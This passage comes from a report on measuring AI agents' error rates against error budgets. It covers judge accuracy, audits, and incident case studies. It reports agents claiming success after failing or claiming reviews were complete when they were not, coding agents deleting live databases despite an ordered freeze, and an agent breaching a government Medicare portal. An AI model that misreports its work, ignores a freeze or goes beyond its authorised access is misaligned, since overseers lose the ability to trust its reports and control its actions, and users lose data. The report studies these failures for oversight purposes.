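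The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average because an average could hide a rare disaster, but the safety score can hide one too. Ten low-severity violations in 1,000 runs give a score of 0.9975. If one of the ten is instead a high-severity violation, such as a large payment to a stranger, the score falls only to about 0.9968.

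### The right result by the wrong procedure

Checking the final database doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules along the way. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right end state but fails at least one of six further checks. The checks cover whether the agent obeyed company policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions.

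Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one check. On the shop tasks, counting only clean successes lowers GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. Mistral-Large-3 therefore ranks above Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary score but below it on the stricter one. GPT-5 had the highest rate of clean success on all four attempts, at only 24% of tasks.

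GPT-5 also served as the grader. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs it had flagged as corrupt and agreed with about 94% of its verdicts, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. "Corrupt" is a strong word for some of these runs. Depending on the model, breaches of policy made up 24% to 35% of the errors in the flagged airline runs, and wrong statements about policy made up 26% to 48%. The rest included invented data and unanswered questions. In one recurring error, GPT-5 told the customer it would do something and then never issued the command.

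Most of the violations in a count can also be trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 128 of 140 runs by that model, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade but which need not affect the result.

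The choice of what to count can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5's error rate on the shop tasks is 21% if only the end state counts, and 42% if all six checks count too. The sample policy counts only wrong amounts, recipients and refusals. The shop should also count skipped identity checks, even when the money reaches the right person, because skipping them will eventually send money to a stranger. It can track violations of a message format rule separately.

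### Claims of success after a failure

When an agent admits it has failed, the shop can add the failure to its error count without having to detect it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents do this in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5. In 36% of the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent claimed success in its last message. In 44%, it admitted that it couldn't finish, handed the customer to a person or was still asking for permission. In the remaining 21%, the last message was unclear.

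Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and a human check of 200 messages agreed with the results 91.5% of the time. The search looked only at wording, so the 36% could include agents that refunded the wrong amount as well as agents that refunded nothing. Both are silent failures, so the difference matters little for the shop's count.

The share of failures that ended with a claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking. In an older set of runs on a test called AppWorld, GPT-4o and other models of that time recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one had to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 76% of the 1,879 failures with a verdict.

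The share of failures reported as successes also varied with the kind of task. On τ²-bench's shop tasks, agents claimed success in 47% of failures, or about one in ten of all runs. On the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the phone, the share was 3%. Advani treats this as only a hint that independent checking helps, because telecom was the only set of tasks of this type and may differ in other ways. A customer waiting for a refund can also check, but often only days later, when the money fails to arrive.

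If the refund agent's ten wrong runs followed the pattern of the shop tasks, it would claim success in about five, admit failure in three and give an unclear report in two. A shop that relied on the agent's reports would record three failures and believe it had seven left in its error budget.

Agents also exaggerate how thoroughly they have worked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's memory, and nothing obstructed the work. Each agent had instructions to report how it had scoped its review. The test was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file if it read a single line found only in that file.

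| Model | Covered every file | Incomplete, and said so | Incomplete, and didn't mention it | Incomplete, but claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

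Each model completed 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the five scenarios and completed 40. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading: the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it had left some files unread. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had covered every file. In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents. This improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

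Evidence from real work is consistent with these tests. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded. Resolving such a problem took 4.3 more messages from the user on average, and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

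These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be averaged into one rate of dishonesty. Advani's 36% is a share of failed runs, Smyth and colleagues' 80% is a share of incomplete reviews, and Yang and colleagues' 37% is a share of all reports, many of them about work that succeeded. The shop needs the share of failed runs for its budget, because it shows how many failures the shop would miss if it relied on the agent's own messages.

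### Agents that look after a running service

When an agent repairs a web service, its mistakes use up the service's error budget, so they can be measured in units that operators already use. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of three demonstration applications with simulated users. Each run introduced about 60 faults over an hour, including bad code, wrong settings and lost connections, and monitoring continued for another half hour. Each fault lasted four to 12 minutes, and about six were active at any time. The agent could read the alerts and act every two minutes.

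To measure harm to users, Tian and colleagues add up the degraded traffic over the run:

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt

Here e is the share of requests that fail, ℓ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q is the number of requests per second. The result is this total divided by the total from a run with the same faults and no intervention. A result of 80% means the agent prevented a fifth of the harm, while 150% means users would have been better off without it.

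The experiment covered a fixed set of scripted rules and nine agent designs, each with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Harm ranged from 77% to 151% of the baseline. With GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine agents reduced harm. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine increased it, and so did the scripted rules. Harm with OpenAI's coding agent Codex was 86% of the baseline using GPT-5.6 Luna and 132% using Kimi K2.5, so the same software could help or hurt depending on the model.

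The smaller differences mean little, because the agent ORBIT never took any action yet scored 93% and 99% instead of 100%. The agent OpsMem took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and scored 124%. Either those five actions did a lot of damage or the measure varies widely by chance, and it's hard to tell which with only one do-nothing recording per comparison. The worst result is harder to attribute to chance, since that agent took 68 actions and users suffered 51% more degraded traffic.

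Tian and colleagues halved the score of any run in which an agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords or deleting the whole environment, but no agent attempted one. Because there were only 54 runs by model-based agents, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% of runs, by the rule of three. Agents did act on services unrelated to the incident, and such actions made up 35% of the worst agent's total.

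For each fault, the main score gives the agent a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, another third for then finding the cause, and the last third for then repairing the fault before the test removes it. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and the scripted rules, which use no language model, came second with 33.5. None of the systems tested repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Code identified the right service but tried two changes that didn't help and a patch that the system rejected. It reached the correct remedy, which was to undo the last release, about two minutes before the fault expired.

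Agents do much better when they face one problem at a time. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 90 separate problems, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents diagnosed 38% to 73% of the problems and fixed 40% to 79%, depending on the combination of agent and model. Tian and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they gave one of their own agents fewer faults to repair. It repaired half the faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and under 1% in the full test. The shorter runs also gave it more time for each fault, so the number of faults explains only part of the drop.

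A company that based its error budget on single problems would therefore expect far more repairs than it would get on a bad day. SRE-Marathon may understate how many repairs to expect, because Tian and colleagues deliberately made faults more frequent than in a typical hour and chose models for their price.

### Applying test results to live requests

An agent's failure rate in a test depends on the mix of tasks, so it can badly mislead the shop if real requests have a different mix. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.5% of ordinary test cases wrong and 20% of foreign-currency cases. If half the test cases involve foreign currency, the overall failure rate is about 10%. If only 3% of real requests do, the expected rate is 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 20%, or about 1.1%, which is 11 wrong runs a month. In a holiday month when the foreign-currency share rises to 8%, it's about 21 wrong runs, although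 the agent hasn't changed.

The shop can therefore make better use of a test by recording a failure rate for each kind of request and weighting the rates by the current month's traffic. It also has to estimate the cost of failures from its own records, because τ-bench marks a run as failed whether the agent refunded $5 too much or sent $5,000 to a stranger.

Simulated customers add another source of error. Cao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, and it sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry the action out. Real customers also do things that a test may not include, such as sending a photograph of the wrong item. Their behaviour changes after the agent goes live, and reweighting the test cases can't correct for a kind of request that none of them covers.

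## Estimating an agent's error rate when the grader also errs

A web server records an error when it returns one, but a person or program must judge an agent's run before a mistake such as a wrong refund can be counted. All of these graders make mistakes too. If an agent fails on only 1% of runs, a grader that wrongly fails a few percent of good runs can produce more false failures than there are real failures.

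### Four kinds of grader

The shop can check the result with a program, have a person review the run, wait for a later signal such as a complaint, or have a language model read the record of the run and give a verdict. A model in this role is usually called a judge.

| Grader | Cost per run | Delay | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the final state | Almost nothing once the rules exist | Seconds | Whatever the rules leave out, and good results their author didn't foresee |
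| Person | About five minutes of staff time | Hours to days | Subtle faults, and policies that people read differently |
| Later signals, such as complaints and reversed payments | Nothing extra | Days to weeks | Mistakes that customers don't notice or don't mind |
| Model judge | A few cents or less | Seconds to minutes | Failures that look like successes in the transcript |

A live shop has no answer key like the one in τ-bench, and answer keys can also be too narrow. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,302 runs of agents doing tasks on websites. The official rule-based checks accepted only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, a rule may accept only one listing when another also meets the request.

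People disagree too. A second expert who labelled some of those runs agreed with the first on 89% of them. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two reviewers read 80 conversations with an agent that takes food orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and eight conversations were on both lists. In seven of the eight disputed cases, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Wrongly failing good runs would be worse for the refund agent's budget than missing defects. A reviewer who did this once in 100 runs would double the apparent failure rate of an agent that fails 1% of the time, so a second person should confirm each failure before it counts.

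Complaints and reversed payments take no extra work to collect, but they arrive late. Suppose they take 14 days and the agent starts getting 10% of its refunds wrong. It will make about 47 mistakes before the first complaint, and the 30-day budget will always have verdicts for only 16 days. tianpan.co recommends showing the period without verdicts as "unknown" instead of healthy, and treating verdicts that are overdue by more than a set number of days as an incident in itself. The shop should also compare each week's complaints with those from earlier weeks after the same number of days. If a third of complaints usually arrive within a week, three complaints in the first week probably mean nine in total.

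### How often model judges are wrong

Model judges are cheap enough to grade every run. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) paid about $5 to have a small model grade 2,160 customer-service runs on τ²-bench. Two people labelled 120 of those runs as a reference, without seeing any automatic verdicts.

The small model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict on a second reading 98% of the time. But it passed nearly everything, including all 11 labelled runs in which the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse. In one case, the agent cancelled a reservation that wasn't eligible for cancellation, and the conversation ended politely. Adding the policy document to the judge's instructions did not change those 11 verdicts.

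A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11. With the policy document, it became stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad. It caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the reviewers considered correct in every respect.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested newer judges on software patches by 35 coding agents and on customer-service conversations from τ-bench. Li checked the patches against automated test results and the conversations against the final database.

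| Runs and judge | Failed runs that the judge passed | Good runs that the judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (Im), GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 3% |
| Customer service (Im), GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | 30% | 23% |
| Coding patches (Li), Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| Coding patches (Li), GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% |
| Coding patches (Li), GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |
| Customer service (Li), GPT-5 mini | 57% | 19% |
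| Customer service (Li), GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 79% |

The coding figures are medians across the 35 agents. Im reports errors as shares of all runs, and the table converts them using the 43% of runs that the reviewers considered wrong.

A rule that the database check ignores partly explains GPT-6 Sol's 79% in the last row. The rule forbids agents from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of the good Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversations that it failed. GPT-4o broke the rule much less often. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o was actually nine points worse than Claude, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 18 points ahead, so a company that relied on this judge would have chosen the worse agent.

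Judges have also become stricter on the web tasks. None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025 had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed had in fact failed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a precision of 77% to 89% for more recent general-purpose judges on the same benchmark, but these judges passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs.

Judges do especially badly with agents that claim a success they didn't achieve. Advani measured how well five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, separated such runs from real successes. The score is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 on τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it first needed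 training on runs with known results.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing messages as evidence. Li tested a version of this on the coding patches by randomly adding the agent's final message to what the judge saw, and found no detectable rise in how often the judge accepted failed patches. The two results may be compatible, because a patch gives the judge something to inspect besides the agent's account, while in a customer-service transcript the confident message may be the most prominent evidence.

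A judge can also detect an error that never gets counted. In one batch of 100 simulated conversations with the food-ordering agent, the company's automatic gate failed none, although human review confirmed 23 defects. The judge had often described such problems. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or confirmations, but 113 of them ended up under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The gate didn't use the scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. This is one company's system, but a team can easily test for the same fault by feeding in a known bad run and checking whether the error budget goes down.

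### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the shop knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the count. Two quantities describe the judge:

- Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that the judge fails.
- Specificity is the share of good runs that the judge passes.

The judge's measured failure rate combines the failures it catches with the good runs it wrongly fails:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

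Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. The paper estimates the share of correct answers rather than failures, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped in its formula.

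Suppose the refund agent's judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good runs.

| Per 1,000 runs | 1% true failures | 2% true failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs that the judge fails | 8 | 16 |
| Good runs that the judge fails | 49.5 | 49 |
| Measured failure rate | 5.75% | 6.5% |

The correction gives the true error rate in both cases. In the first, (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.75 = 1%.

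The difficulty is that a doubling of the true failure rate moves the measured rate by only 0.75 points. To tell 5.75% from 6.5% with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the shop needs about 16,000 runs before the change and another 16,000 after it. With a perfect grader, it would need about 2,300 in each period. For the refund agent, the judge turns a wait of a little over two months into one of 16. (Checking one month against a fixed budget takes fewer runs, because only one of the two figures varies by chance.)

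This imaginary judge is also better than any in the table of test results, each of which has a much higher error rate on either failed or good runs. With the error rates of GPT-5.6 Sol in Im's runs, the shop would need about 130,000 runs in each period, or 11 years of refunds. That estimate is probably too high, because many τ²-bench tasks tempt the agent to break a rule and ordinary refunds should be easier to judge. The shop would have to label some of its own runs to find out how much easier.

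### When the judge's error rates are slightly wrong

The correction is very sensitive to specificity when failures are rare. Suppose the shop believes its judge wrongly fails 5% of good runs, but it actually fails 6%. For an agent with 1% true failures, the measured rate is 0.8% + 0.06 × 99% = 6.74%, and the corrected estimate is (0.0674 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or about 2.3%, more than twice the true rate. If the judge actually fails 4% of good runs, the corrected estimate is −0.3%, which is impossible.

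Each percentage point of error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.3 points, because the formula divides by 0.75. That divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J before trusting any corrected figure. For Li's coding judges, the median J was between 0.19 and 0.38, so a one-point error would move the estimate by between 2.6 and 5.3 points.

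To measure the judge's specificity to within one point with 95% confidence, the shop has to label about 1,800 good runs by hand, and the corrected failure rate is still uncertain by 1.3 points. If people ignored the judge and counted the failures in 1,800 random runs themselves, they would know the failure rate to within about half a point. For an agent this reliable, calibrating the judge therefore takes more labeling than it saves, unless the shop can reuse the calibration for a long time.

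Lee and colleagues show that a calibration remains valid when the mix of good and bad runs changes, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. But those rates often depend on which model produced the work. Fiedler found that one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on biology answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5. Li used error rates measured on one version of a coding agent to correct the verdicts on the next. The correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

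Li also found that judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a more capable agent. If the same is true of refunds, the judge would miss a larger share of the agent's mistakes after an upgrade to a more capable model. The measured failure rate would then fall by more than the true one, and the shop would appear to have more of its error budget left than it did.

Zhang and colleagues point out that when a judge passes everything, the measured error rate is zero and the formula always gives a corrected rate of zero or less, even for the batch where people confirmed 23 defects.

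### Alerts and automatic stops

Suppose the shop feeds uncorrected verdicts into its error budget. An agent that fails exactly the allowed 1% of runs then has a measured failure rate of 5.75%, so its burn rate stays at 5.75 and the slow-burn alert never clears. The judge marks about 58 runs a month as failures, but only eight are real, so an engineer who investigates them all finds nothing wrong in about six of every seven.

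The sample policy requires a person to approve every refund after the eleventh wrong run. If wrong runs are counted from the judge's raw verdicts, an agent that is on target reaches that point in about six days. An agent that never made a mistake would reach it within a week, since the judge would still wrongly fail 50 of its runs a month. The policy would almost permanently stop both agents from issuing refunds without approval.

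Correcting the count first removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. Even if the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, the corrected number of failures for this agent would be above 20 in about one month in seven, and below zero about as often. A rule that reduces the agent's autonomy based on that number would mostly respond to chance. A judge's failure verdicts should therefore stop a low-volume agent automatically only if a person has confirmed them or there are far more of them than usual.

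### Auditing a random sample

The simplest remedy is for people to review a random sample of runs each month. The table gives the chance that the review finds no failures, assuming the reviewer spends five minutes on each run and makes no mistakes.

| Runs audited | Staff time | Clean audit at 1% failures | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 hours | 61% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 8 hours | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
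| 300 | 25 hours | 5% | 0.2% | almost never |

An audit of 100 runs will nearly always reveal an agent that fails 5% of the time, but it does little to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate. Precision depends on the number of runs audited and hardly at all on total traffic, so audits suit large services best. tianpan.co describes auditing 1% to 10% of high-volume traffic as normal practice. For the refund agent, that is 10 to 100 runs a month, and 10 is too few to be useful. A service with a million runs could learn a good deal from 0.1% of them. The delay is the review time, typically a few days, and reviewers can start the day after a release.

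A judge can stretch an audit slightly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method, prediction-powered inference, as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In the version Fiedler gives, adapted here to count failures,

estimate = failure rate in the audit + λ × (judged rate on all runs − judged rate on audited runs)

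Suppose human reviewers find three failures in 200 audited runs, or 1.5%. The judge fails 7% of those runs but only 5.75% of the whole month's, so the audited sample seems slightly worse than average and the estimate should come down. The reduction is the 1.25-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ, which depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human ones. For the imaginary judge, λ is about 0.14, so the estimate becomes 1.5% − 0.14 × 1.25%, or about 1.3%.

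This method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The main term comes from human labels, so a poor judge adds little information but doesn't bias the estimate. The audited runs must be a random sample of the traffic in question, so last month's audit can't simply be reused. The gain is small, since at best 200 audited runs with the judge are as informative as about 223 without it. Li found a similarly small gain when comparing versions of coding agents, where the method narrowed the intervals by about 5% at 80 labelled tasks.

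### Reviewing what the judge flags

The shop gets more from its judge by using it to choose which runs people read. Checking all 58 runs that the judge marks as failures takes reviewers about five hours a month and finds eight of the ten real failures. They can do this the next day, and only confirmed failures count against the budget.

The shop should also check a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. If it reads 100 of those 942 runs and all 58 that the judge failed, its estimate of the month's failures will typically be off by about four. If it instead read 158 runs chosen at random from the whole month, the estimate would typically be off by about seven. At 100,000 runs a month, the judge would fail 5,750, so the shop would have to sample those too instead of reading them all.

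The improvement depends on the judge catching most failures. GPT-4.1 mini caught only 8% of them in Im's runs, so reviewing every run it marked as failed would find about one wrong refund in ten. Li also tried a related design on coding agents, with extra audits on tasks where the judge gave two versions different verdicts, but it was no more precise than a random audit. If the judge misses a new kind of failure, the confirmed count stays low, and reviewers can find those failures only in the sample of passed runs.

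### Alerts on changes

The judge's usual level of false alarms matters less if the shop looks only for changes in the number of runs the judge fails. The refund agent's judge normally fails about 58 runs a month, and this number typically varies by about seven by chance. An alert that fires above 70 would go off by chance in about 4% of months. It would catch a rise in true failures from 1% to 5% nearly every time, but a rise to 2% only about a quarter of the time. A similar weekly alert would catch a jump to 10% more than nine times in ten. Trend alerts can therefore detect a breakdown quickly, but they are a poor way to tell whether an agent is within a budget of ten failures.

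They also assume that the judge's error rates stay constant. One update in Li's data combined a new configuration with changes to the software around the model, and it lowered the true success rate by 0.4 points. The measured rate rose by 8 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and by nearly 10 with GPT-6 Sol. Judging a fixed set of old runs again would show whether the judge had changed, but not whether it had become worse at judging the new version's work. The shop should restart the baseline after every change to the agent and audit the new version's runs directly.

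### Checking only the riskiest actions

A program can catch some mistakes without judging the whole conversation. The shop can write one that blocks any refund that exceeds the price of the order, goes to an account other than the one that paid, or repeats a refund already made. The program runs before the money moves, so it catches these mistakes with almost no delay, and it works as well for ten runs as for a million.

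Im tested an even simpler check, which compared whether the database changed with whether it should have. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only two of the 55 fully correct runs. But it missed 25 runs in which a change was due and the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. It also used the benchmark's information about when a change was due. The shop can supply that information for an order outside the refund period, but for a scratched table somebody has to decide whether a change is due.

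Where no rule applies, people can approve the largest payments, as the sample policy already requires. If 3% of 1,000 monthly refunds exceed $200, people must review 30 a month. At five minutes each, that takes two and a half hours, and those customers wait perhaps a day. At 100,000 runs a month, the reviews would take 250 hours. They give the shop a complete count of the mistakes that could cost it most, but they don't measure the agent's overall error rate, because large refunds may go wrong more or less often than small ones.

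Using a model to approve each action is risky because the model can reject valid requests. Im placed a checking model in front of every database change and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In two runs that Im traced, the checker rejected valid requests because it received only a shortened record of the conversation. In one, the software cut off every message after 800 characters, so the checker never received the order's status, which began at character 950.

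## Case reports of severe and irreversible agent failures

People approve the shop's largest payments because mistakes there could cost the most, but every mistake counts equally against the error budget. Ten wrong refunds of $50 cost the shop $500 and use up the month's budget. A single wrong refund of $100,000, which could come from dropping the decimal point in $1,000.00, uses only a tenth of it. The agent would be within its target in either case.

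*Embracing Risk* lists loss of trust, lost revenue and bad press among the effects of a failure, but Google tracks unplanned downtime because some of those effects are very hard to measure. Google still treats some failures as more serious than others, and would take a service down over leaked private contacts but not over missing profile pictures. Agents have already deleted live databases and opened files they had no permission to read.

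### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July.

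Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually. Neither account includes how long he took to notice the deletion.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now tells users that development changes don't directly modify the data of a published app. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to make changes. An error-budget policy has the same weakness if it tells an agent to stop making changes but doesn't remove its access.

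The second deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that this took nine seconds. Crane alerted the chief executive of Railway, which hosted the database, within ten minutes. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

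Railway eventually recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains what the company changed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deletions requested by a program used to take effect immediately, while customers who deleted something through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The 48-hour delay now applies to both. The agent had also used a credential that gave it access to everything in the customer's account. Railway already offered narrower credentials and promised to make the choice clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets the company's explanation as a partial admission of blame.

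Railway had an earlier warning about the danger of immediate deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help recovering storage deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent was involved, but the lack of a delay was just as dangerous either way.

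### Files taken from a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

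| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |

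The government announced the breach on 24 September. Its own systems had not detected the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister wanted investigators to find out why.

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the health statistics the agent copied were aggregate figures. The direct harm therefore seems small, but restoring a backup or deleting OpenAI's copies can't reverse it, because an outsider has already read the files.

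The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force. OpenAI also began monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. The company says this let it report a later intrusion to New South Wales within 48 hours. In November the government accepted more than 15 recommendations from an urgent review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents.

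A rolling window can miss a failure that is recorded late. The shop's sample policy counts wrong runs in the last 30 days. If it dated each failure by when the run took place, a failure with this 54-day delay would have left the window 24 days before anyone recorded it, and the agent would never have lost any autonomy. The shop should count a severe failure from the day it discovers it.

### How often such failures happen

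None of these reports gives a failure rate, which would require the number of runs in which an agent could have done the same damage. Neither SaaStr nor Fortune says how often Replit's agent worked on a live database without deleting it. The count of failures is also incomplete, because the public hears only about incidents that a victim or developer discloses. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, testing or use.

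The Medicare case comes closest to providing a denominator for a failure rate. OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Infobae counts at least four intrusions into Australian government sites. If those were the only intrusions in one billion runs, the success rate would be 99.9999996%. An objective of 99.999% would allow 10,000 failures in a billion runs, so the four intrusions would use 0.04% of the error budget. But this isn't an estimate of the actual rate, because it counts intrusions in only one country and many of the runs may have had no internet access.

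A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. For 300 million clean records, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 100 million, but only if the records were independent and the review would have caught every intrusion. Infobae's account doesn't establish either condition.

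### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

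OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

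OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an incident in a training run on 20 September. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

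These pauses resemble a release freeze because the companies stopped risky work and used the time to improve their safeguards. But they reportedly paused because of incidents and their own judgement, not because a failure rate crossed a limit. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that, because the model reportedly didn't stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. That conclusion must rest on some count of failures, but a count isn't the same as a threshold agreed in advance.

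A release freeze leaves the current version running, but OpenAI's September pause stopped the models from using tools at all, which is closer to taking down the service that leaked private contacts. A freeze under Thurgood's policy ends when the service is back within its objective, whereas OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

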